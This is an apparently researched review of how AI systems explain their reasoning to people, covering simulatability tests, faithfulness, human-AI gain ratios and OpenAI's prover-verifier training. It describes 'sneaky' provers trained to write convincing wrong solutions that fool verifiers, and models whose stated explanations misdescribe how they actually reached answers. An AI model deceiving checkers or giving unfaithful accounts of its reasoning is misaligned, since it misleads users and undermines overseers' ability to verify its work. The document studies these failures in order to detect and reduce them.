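# Evaluating how well AI systems communicate their reasoning to human collaborators

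## What it means for an AI system to communicate its reasoning

An AI system communicates its reasoning when a person can learn from its output why an answer is correct or how the system reached it, and can use that knowledge. Most of the research concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. These models now answer questions in medicine, software and mathematics that many of their users could not answer on their own. A user who gets only the answer can only accept or reject it, but one who also gets the reasons for it may notice a mistake or see how to adapt the solution when the problem changes slightly.

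A model might give those grounds in two kinds of text. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It can help the model reach the answer even if no one reads it, so a reader may not be able to follow it. An explanation is text that a model writes to tell a reader why an answer is correct or how the model reached it.

Developers usually rate a model by its solo accuracy, the share of problems it gets right working alone, but a model with high solo accuracy can still be a poor helper. In a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Researchers therefore ask whether communicating reasoning is a separate ability or one that comes with being a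 good model overall.

### Four things a reader might gain

Suppose a nurse asks a model how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 8 kilograms. The model outputs 120 milligrams, with the explanation that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram and that 15 times 8 is 120. The explanation lets the nurse predict the model's output for other children, which would presumably be 150 milligrams for a 10-kilogram child. She can also check the answer by looking up the rate and redoing the multiplication, and she can make a better decision about what to give. Later, on a ward with no computer, she may be able to work out a dose herself.

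Prediction, checking and decision match a scheme in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022). Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that had tested whether explanations improve people's understanding of machine-learning models. Every quantitative measure they found concerned the model's answers, the model's errors or the correct answers to the task. Success at predicting a model's outputs from its explanations is called simulatability.

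Measuring what a person can do later without the AI requires a separate test. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) specifies that, for people who judge whether online claims are true, this test must use new claims, take place after a delay, and give them no access to the AI. If the claims are old, people may only be remembering the answers, and without a delay they may be relying on what is still fresh in their minds.

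An explanation can help a reader predict a model's output without helping them judge whether that output is correct. If the model works from a wrong rate of 25 milligrams per kilogram, its explanation still lets the nurse predict the next output perfectly, but a nurse who does not know the right rate will give the wrong dose. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that explanations derived from the model alone can help a reader understand how the model behaves. Such explanations cannot improve the reader's understanding of the correct answers, or of where the model errs, unless the reader already knows something about the task.

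Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They illustrate this with a maze. An AI answers that a path through the maze exists and highlights one. A person can trace the highlighted path far faster than she could search the maze, and she doesn't need to know how the AI found it. (If the highlighted path runs through a wall, another path may still exist.) Most explanations in the earlier studies they reviewed did not allow this kind of verification. A typical one highlighted the words that most influenced a model's verdict on a review. A reader can learn from this what influenced the model, but not whether the verdict is correct.

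### Legibility, faithfulness and plausibility

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning and find its errors. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets a high standard, under which the reader should understand the output well enough to spot any error in it. Legibility depends on the reader, so the same proof can be legible to a number theorist but not to a first-year student.

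Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against conflating the two. They write that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

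An AI system's explanation can be plausible and legible without being faithful to the computation that produced its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which anyone who can add would understand, instead of the two paths it had used.

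How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. The school procedure lets a child check that 95 is right, and it would teach her to add. It helps her less if she wants to predict the system, because she would expect it to make the mistakes of someone who forgets to carry. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends explanations of this kind. It argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification rather than a record of the mechanism, and that people have no transparent access to their own mechanisms either. This defense seems fair when the reader wants to know whether an answer is right, but it is less reassuring when she wants to know what led the system to its answer, as an auditor would.

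Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to measure. A researcher can test legibility by counting how many errors readers find, and plausibility by asking readers how convinced they are. But nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and even Anthropic's tracing captured only a fraction of the computation on short prompts. Researchers therefore use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

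### Four quantities and a ratio

To find out what a model does for people, a study can measure the person alone, the AI alone, the two together, and the person afterwards. Joint accuracy measures the two together, as the share of problems a person gets right while using the AI. Transfer is how much working with the AI changes what the person can later do without it.

The following scores, out of 100, are invented.

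| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 90 | 80 |
| Person with the AI | 65 | 72 |
| Person afterwards, without the AI | 52 | 60 |
| Share of the available gain | 37.5% | 73% |

The bottom row answers a simple question: of the improvement that the AI's solo accuracy puts within reach, how much arrives at the person? The gain ratio is

(joint − person) / (AI − person).

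For Model A, that is (65 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 15 out of 40. For Model B, it is (72 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 22 out of 30. Model A scores ten points higher than Model B when working alone, but its users score seven points lower than Model B's and retain almost nothing after they lose access to it.

The formula has a precedent in work on supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) trained strong models on error-prone labels from weaker ones, then measured what fraction of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score this training recovered. Their measure, "performance gap recovered", has the same form as the formula, with the weak model in the person's place.

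The table lacks a comparison needed to interpret the transfer figures. Model B's users improved from 50 to 60, but they might have improved without AI just by spending time on the problems. Trattner proposes two comparison groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. If practice alone would have brought people to 63, Model B's users learned something but scored three points lower than they would have by practising without it.

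A high gain ratio also does not prove that any reasoning was communicated. A person who copies every answer from Model A scores 90 and has a ratio of 100% without reading any explanation. People may do something similar in practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. In one form of help, a model split each task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it, but on the questions that the same model got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This pattern is consistent with people relying on the model more and correcting it less, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of the help.

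Average accuracy hides cases in which an AI leads a person to abandon a correct judgment, but recording each case individually reveals them. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns. The AI has misled the person when the first judgment was right but the AI's output and the final decision were wrong. Researchers who credit explanations with a rise in joint accuracy should be able to show that this pattern did not become more common.

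### Where the ratio breaks down

The gain ratio treats the AI's solo accuracy as the ceiling. When the AI and the person score the same, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the AI is only slightly better, small errors change the ratio greatly. A two-point error in joint accuracy moves the ratio by 5 percentage points if the AI leads by 40 points, and by 100 if it leads by 2. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the same warning about their own measure, which divides the improvement in predicting a model by the largest improvement possible.

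The ratio has the wrong sign when the AI scores lower than the person does alone. If the person scores 60 alone, the AI 50 and the pair 55, the ratio is (55 − 60) / (50 − 60), or 50%, even though the AI lowered the person's score. The reverse error occurs in real data. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports that people alone answered 55.5% of a set of questions correctly and the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%, yet it estimates that working with the model raised people's accuracy by 16 points. The ratio would be about −97% despite this improvement. With the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, people gained an estimated 24 points, so the ratio would be about 155%, which makes no sense as a share. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the performance gap recovered as invalid wherever the weak model beats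 the supposed ceiling.

Campagner and colleagues call it augmentation when a person and an AI working together beat the person alone, and synergy when they beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy is not the usual outcome. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So the ratio will often be usable, but researchers have to check that it is in each study.

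Where it is not, it may help to use a different ceiling, the score of an ideal referee who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it. In Shi and colleagues' data, the unaided raters scored 62.5% and one of the models scored 65.3%, so the available gain is 2.8 points by the usual calculation. The referee would score 78.0%, because the people and the model made different mistakes.

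Even a well-behaved ratio doesn't show how accurate people are with the model's help. A model that scores 55 alone and raises people's scores from 50 to 54 delivers 80% of the available gain, but its users still do far worse than Model A's. Any comparison should therefore report joint accuracy alongside the ratio.

### What would show a distinct capability

An ability is a distinct capability if solo accuracy cannot predict its scores, even after allowing for measurement error. One sign would be that models rank differently on solo and joint accuracy, as the invented Models A and B do. Two models are too few to show that a capability is distinct, though, because two unrelated measures would order them differently half the time. A narrower gap in joint accuracy is weaker evidence than a reversed ranking. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8B by 32 points in solo accuracy, but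 only nominally, by about six points, when people worked with the models.

Researchers can keep a model's answers fixed, change only the explanations, and test whether readers catch more errors or make better decisions. This is more informative than comparing two different models, which differ in many ways besides how well they explain themselves.

Researchers can also correlate scores on two tests across many models. A weak correlation suggests that the tests measure different abilities, but noise can produce one too. If two tests measure the same ability and their reliabilities (the share of the variation in scores that is not noise) are 0.8 and 0.5, the expected correlation between the observed scores is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.63. Small samples add uncertainty. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.41 to 0.78. And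 if all the models score between 88 and 92 when working alone, solo accuracy varies too little to predict much.

Riedl and Weidmann encountered a version of the problem when they compared people's skill working alone with their skill using AI. They studied people rather than models, but the statistics are the same. The estimated correlation between the two skills was 0.34 in the full sample and 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, whose solo skill was measured more precisely. The two skills still looked separate in the second group, but much less so.

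A stronger model may solve a problem by steps that are too long or too unfamiliar for its reader, in which case its extra ability makes its reasoning harder to follow. The rival view is that models explain better as they improve, so explanation needs no separate measure. In support of this view, a model with no sound solution has no sound reasoning to pass on. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* puts the claim in theoretical terms, describing the capacity to explain as "not a separate faculty" but an extension of the range of outputs that a system must get right.

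Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, offer some of the best evidence for the rival view. They asked ten models of different sizes to classify short texts and then edit each text just enough to change their own classification. A model that can do this has identified what its classification depends on. The success rate correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But size is only a proxy for how accurate a model is on its own, and the study did not have people use the explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues caution that their measures may not capture whether people find an explanation understandable or useful.

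The trend toward more faithful explanations in larger models may not continue among the most capable ones. Mayne and colleagues tested how much a model's explanations help other models, standing in for human readers, to predict its answers. In the openly available Qwen 3 family, explanations from larger models helped steadily more. The researchers found no clear trend among the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they suggest that the link between size and faithfulness no longer holds beyond a modest level of ability.

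## Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model reached one answer, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers compare readers' predictions with the model's actual answers and use the result as one proxy for faithfulness.

Later studies build on a version by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (a different team from Chen, Feng and colleagues, who wrote the 2022 review). It works as follows:

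1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. To "Can eagles fly?" it answers "yes", with the explanation that all birds can fly.
2. A person or another model writes a related question, such as "Can penguins fly?" Researchers call this a counterfactual, because it asks what the model would have answered if the question had been different.
3. A reader infers the model's answer from the explanation. Penguins are birds, so the reader predicts "yes". She may know that penguins can't fly, but her task is to predict the model.
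4. The researchers put the new question to the model and compare. If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

### Earlier tests with people

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an earlier test of this kind on small neural networks in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five algorithms produced the explanations. One, LIME, listed the words or attributes that had most influenced the output, and another showed the most similar case in the network's training data.

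Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the network was wrong as often as it was right, so a participant who gave the correct answer every time would do no better than chance. Some predictions were about the output for an edited input. Half of these edits left the output unchanged, so repeating the original output would do no better than chance either.

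Explanations rarely helped participants predict the model's outputs. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and showing similar cases raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points (1 to 18). Only these two of the twenty reported comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. Participants' ratings of how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output did not predict whether they would get the next output right.

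### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues moved the test to explanations that language models write in prose, and defined two scores. Let C* be the set of new questions for which the explanation lets the reader infer an answer. For a question x′ in that set, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. Then

precision = (number of questions in C* where h(x′) = o(x′)) / (number of questions in C*)

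generality = 1 − (average similarity between two different questions in C*).

Precision measures how often the reader's inferences are right. Generality measures the variety of questions the explanation covers. An explanation that applies only to eagles might be perfectly precise but give the reader almost no information about the model's other answers.

Suppose the eagle explanation comes with five new questions. The model's answers here are invented.

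| New question | Reader infers | Model answers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can owls fly? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no | no |
| Can bats fly? | nothing | yes | not counted |

Bats are not birds, so the explanation implies nothing about them and the question is excluded. Three of the remaining four inferences match the model's answers, which gives a precision of 75%. The match on ostriches counts even though the model is wrong about them.

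One of the similarity scores Chen and colleagues used to measure generality is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share only "fly" out of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. Every other pair has the same similarity, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

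Annotators sometimes disagreed about which questions belong in C*. In one case, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to count a question only if the explanation logically implied an answer, and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge.

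### Results for the models of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. The other task asks which of two replies to an online post people preferred. These models wrote the new questions, ten per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. Three paid annotators who had passed a qualifying exam predicted the model's answer to each new StrategyQA question, and GPT-4 made the predictions for the preference task.

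Precision on StrategyQA ranged from 77% to 84%. The researchers call this low, since random guessing on yes/no questions would give about 50%. In the version published the following year, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) add that explanations written by people were far more precise. The test could still distinguish good explanations from bad ones, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

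In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a bacon sandwich) would be hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the model to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

Explanations that sounded more plausible were no more precise. Across different explanations of the same answer, precision and annotators' plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.01. Noise is unlikely to explain this. Annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.39, so if plausibility and precision measured the same thing, and even a tenth of the variation in precision were signal, the expected correlation would be about 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

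Reasoning text written before the answer was about as precise as a justification written afterwards. This is surprising if reasoning text records how the model decides, though people also struggle to identify which steps in the text the model relied on.

The results are mixed on whether precision rises with solo accuracy. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by about six points on both tasks, as one would expect if better models explain better. But precision was higher on the task where the models were less accurate. It was 89% on the preference questions, where they answered 67% correctly, and 80% on StrategyQA, where they answered 76% correctly. Two models and two tasks are too few to settle the question, and the comparison between tasks also mixes human readers with GPT-4 as a reader.

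### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can hardly predict the exact wording of a summary, as they could a yes-or-no answer. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small units of content and checked how many reappeared in the model's next output. If an explanation lists the key event and a quotation as things a summary should include, and the summary of a new article includes only the event, precision is 50%.

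GPT-4 Turbo produced the outputs and explanations, wrote three new inputs for each explanation, and did the splitting. Three student annotators per task then checked the units. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the output, and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Generality was also higher for news, at about 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for medicine. In a larger automated run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for news and 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine.

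Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarizing, better than they explain uses of knowledge, but their method also worked less well on medicine. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and 38 of the 90 new patient questions lacked a detail that the explanation relied on.

The high news scores may also overstate how useful the explanations are. The researchers had instructed the model to keep its news explanations abstract, and almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation.

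### Prediction before and after the explanation

Precision alone can't show that an explanation helped, because readers might have predicted just as well without it. Readers can instead predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it, as they did in Hase and Bansal's study. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) represents these predictions as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′), where P is the reader, x the original question, y the model's answer, x′ the new question and e the explanation. Only e differs, so a change in accuracy measures the explanation's effect.

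Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison on StrategyQA with 28 student volunteers. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers for 50 original questions, each with seven new ones. Three of the seven came from language models using Chen and colleagues' approach. The other four were more controlled edits:

- swapping a key term for a related one, as when "a car" becomes "a sports car"
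- changing a quantity word, as when "all birds" becomes "some birds"
- adding a relevant fact to the question
- adding an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gain as modest and acknowledge that their sample is small for detecting such effects. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was much larger than the gain in accuracy that might have justified it. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

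The gains looked much larger when Hong and Roth had models make the predictions in place of people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no.

Much of the models' gain came from guessing more often. In one typical condition, where GPT-4 had written both the reasoning text and the new questions, GPT-4.1 guessed on 77% of questions without the reasoning text and 92% with it. The share of all questions it guessed correctly rose from 66% to 81%. On the questions where it guessed, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%, which is close to people's gain.

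The results also depended on the choice of new questions. Volunteers gained six points when the edit added a relevant fact, but lost two on the questions that GPT-3.5 had written. Mayne and colleagues point out a more basic problem with model-written questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the new question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

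Mayne and colleagues avoided this by drawing new questions from real datasets. A model might judge whether one patient has heart disease, then judge another patient whose record differs in at most two respects. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used five models, some of them among the 18, in place of human readers. Explanations raised these readers' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. This is better evidence than the 2023 figures that explanations help, though no people took part.

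Readers got roughly 90% of the benefit of a model's explanation even when researchers replaced it with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The remaining benefit suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but readers seem to gain mainly from seeing any sensible case for the answer.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

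### When a model is predictably wrong

A model can do very well on this test even if the reader learns nothing about the problem from its explanations. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every question and explains that it always does has 100% precision, and its explanation covers every yes/no question. If the model in the bird example had made another mistake by answering "yes" for penguins, its precision would have risen from 75% to 100%.

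The reverse also happens. The Casablanca explanation gave readers a sound reason to expect trouble finding pork, but it was a poor guide to GPT-4's answers. Simulatability measures what a reader learns about the system, so it doesn't show how well an explanation would teach a student about birds or Morocco.

The natural reply is that someone who works with a system needs to know when it will fail. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that an accurate picture of what a model can and cannot do protects people from trusting it too much. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a tool called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behavior in real conversations and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In an example from a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, one of Google's Gemma models kept misreading the range of a simple function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the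 investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the error nearly disappeared. A programmer who learns this doesn't understand the function any better, but she knows when to double-check the model.

This reply seems right, but it assumes the reader can recognize the predicted answer as a mistake. The programmer can work out the function's range herself, but the nurse who didn't know the right dosing rate could predict the model's output and would still give the wrong dose.

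A good score for predicting a model's answers doesn't guarantee that its explanations reveal its failures. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader who knows the subject can predict 95% of its answers by answering the questions herself. She would miss the other 5%, where the model is wrong and she most needs the explanation. Hase and Bansal addressed this by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only new questions on which the model and the stand-in reader disagreed about the correct answer.

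Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning text that made their answers easier to predict. They had planted a cue in some prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored one answer. With this training, the reader scored 35 points higher at detecting whether the cue had changed the model's answer. On ordinary new questions, which are closer to what a collaborator would face, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

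The LessWrong post reports a similar difficulty with the unexpected behaviors that CHIVE found. After training on those cases, models wrote explanations that helped weaker stand-in readers predict which edits to a prompt would change the behavior. Stronger readers, including Claude Opus 4.8, predicted less accurately with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

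## OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment on solutions people can check

A reader who can predict a model's answer may still be unable to tell whether it is right without a solution she can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran what appears to be the first direct test of whether training a model to get more answers right makes its solutions harder for people to check. They gave participants less than a minute per solution and recorded how often and how quickly participants judged it correctly. They also tried a remedy, a kind of training called a prover-verifier game.

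### Training for correct answers alone

The experiment used grade-school word problems. In one, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, four other animals weigh the same or differ by stated amounts, and the task is to find the weight of a container holding all five.

The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family trained on mathematics written by people. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many solutions, a program scored each one by checking only its final answer, and training made high-scoring solutions more likely.

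The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text was largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. The scoring rule did not reward readable solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model, from two stages of this training, and from models trained with the remedy. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would be right half the time. To limit fatigue and learning, they worked no more than four hours and did not find out which of their judgments were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

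Contractors judged solutions from the correctness-trained model less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the starting model. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

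The choice of problems may explain part of this. The researchers dropped problems that a model always or never solved, so those left for a more accurate model were probably harder. But harder problems would not explain why the text became unintelligible.

### How the game works

The remedy adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Training goes in rounds:

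1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions whose correctness they know.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, which they set in the prompt. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

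The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. An error that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next, so the verifier learns to catch that kind of error.

OpenAI gives examples from a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its calculations are all correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

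### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define what the game should achieve with two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about how a weak checker can verify the claims of a stronger party. Let x be a problem and π(x) the prover's solution to it. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. The conditions are

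completeness: for every x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

soundness: for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means that no comparable prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong ones by rejecting everything. Real models satisfy neither condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for verifiers that accepted correct solutions at a high rate and resisted a limited set of attacks.

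The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. Let q be 1 if it does (a correct solution from the helpful prover or an incorrect one from the sneaky prover) and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the reward r(v, q) has to satisfy

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one gets the higher reward. One such rule sets the reward to the verifier's score if the solution fits and to −2 if it does not. Under that rule, the helpful prover would get 0.9 for a correct solution scored at 0.9, 0.2 for a correct solution scored at 0.2, and −2 for any wrong solution.

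The researchers prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold. The proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real models are more limited, and training may not find the stable outcome, so the theorem explains the design but does not guarantee it works.

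The simple rule worked poorly in training. The helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. Their preferred rule compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores no better than average earns −1, even if it fits the role. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses that amount if it does not.

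This rule penalizes the helpful prover by 0.4 for a wrong solution that scores 0.4 above the average, but by 1 for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing. It therefore sometimes favors convincing the verifier over being right, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy the researchers later found.

### Why the verifier's size matters

The game worked about equally well when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and produced weak, rambling provers, one of which answered the question about Shawna's father with "385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round.

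Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work. When the verifier is as capable as the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and exploit them. The researchers acknowledge that better-tuned settings might have made training work with either verifier.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. After the first round, none learned to fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

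This suggests that writing clearly for humans depends on a careful choice of the gap in ability between the prover and its stand-in reader. If the stand-in is too capable, the prover is under little pressure to write clearly for weaker readers.

### The legibility tax

Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. OpenAI states that the game produced half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, meaning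 the accuracy lost in exchange for solutions people can check.

Training only for correctness made a single model better at solving problems but worse at communicating its solutions, which is strong evidence that one ability can improve while the other declines. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since accuracy and legibility rose together over the rounds of the game.

The size of the legibility tax is less certain. The researchers used the same text for the model's working and its write-up, so requiring clarity may have constrained how the model solved problems. They also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. A fairer comparison would match the two models on accuracy and then test how well people can check each one's solutions.

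Another difficulty is that the 45-second limit penalizes length as well as obscurity, and the correctness-only solutions were longer. Contractors who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read. With five minutes per solution, they might have caught many of the errors they missed, but the main experiment used only the 45-second limit.

The scoring may also have counted some careful judgments as mistakes. The researchers defined a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but they asked contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid, so a contractor who rejected a sloppy argument for the right answer would have been marked wrong.

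The problems were easy and had fairly standard solutions, so most contractors could presumably have solved them unaided with a little more time. This makes the decline in the contractors' accuracy more striking, but it is unclear whether the remedy would help people check solutions they could never have found themselves. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which are scarce in fields such as medical advice or historical research.

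The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker still. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which would suggest that what fools a small verifier also fools people. That result comes from a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, which the researchers call potentially flawed. The contractors saw the solutions in training order over about a month, so fatigue could have produced the same decline. Two other plots come from the same pilot, including one of human judgments of solutions from provers trained against a full-sized verifier. The main experiment, with 75 contractors, used only the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so it does not show that people can detect solutions written to mislead them.

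### Does correctness-only training always harm legibility?

The original problem remains. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses an invented algebraic shorthand to plan its moves in puzzle games.

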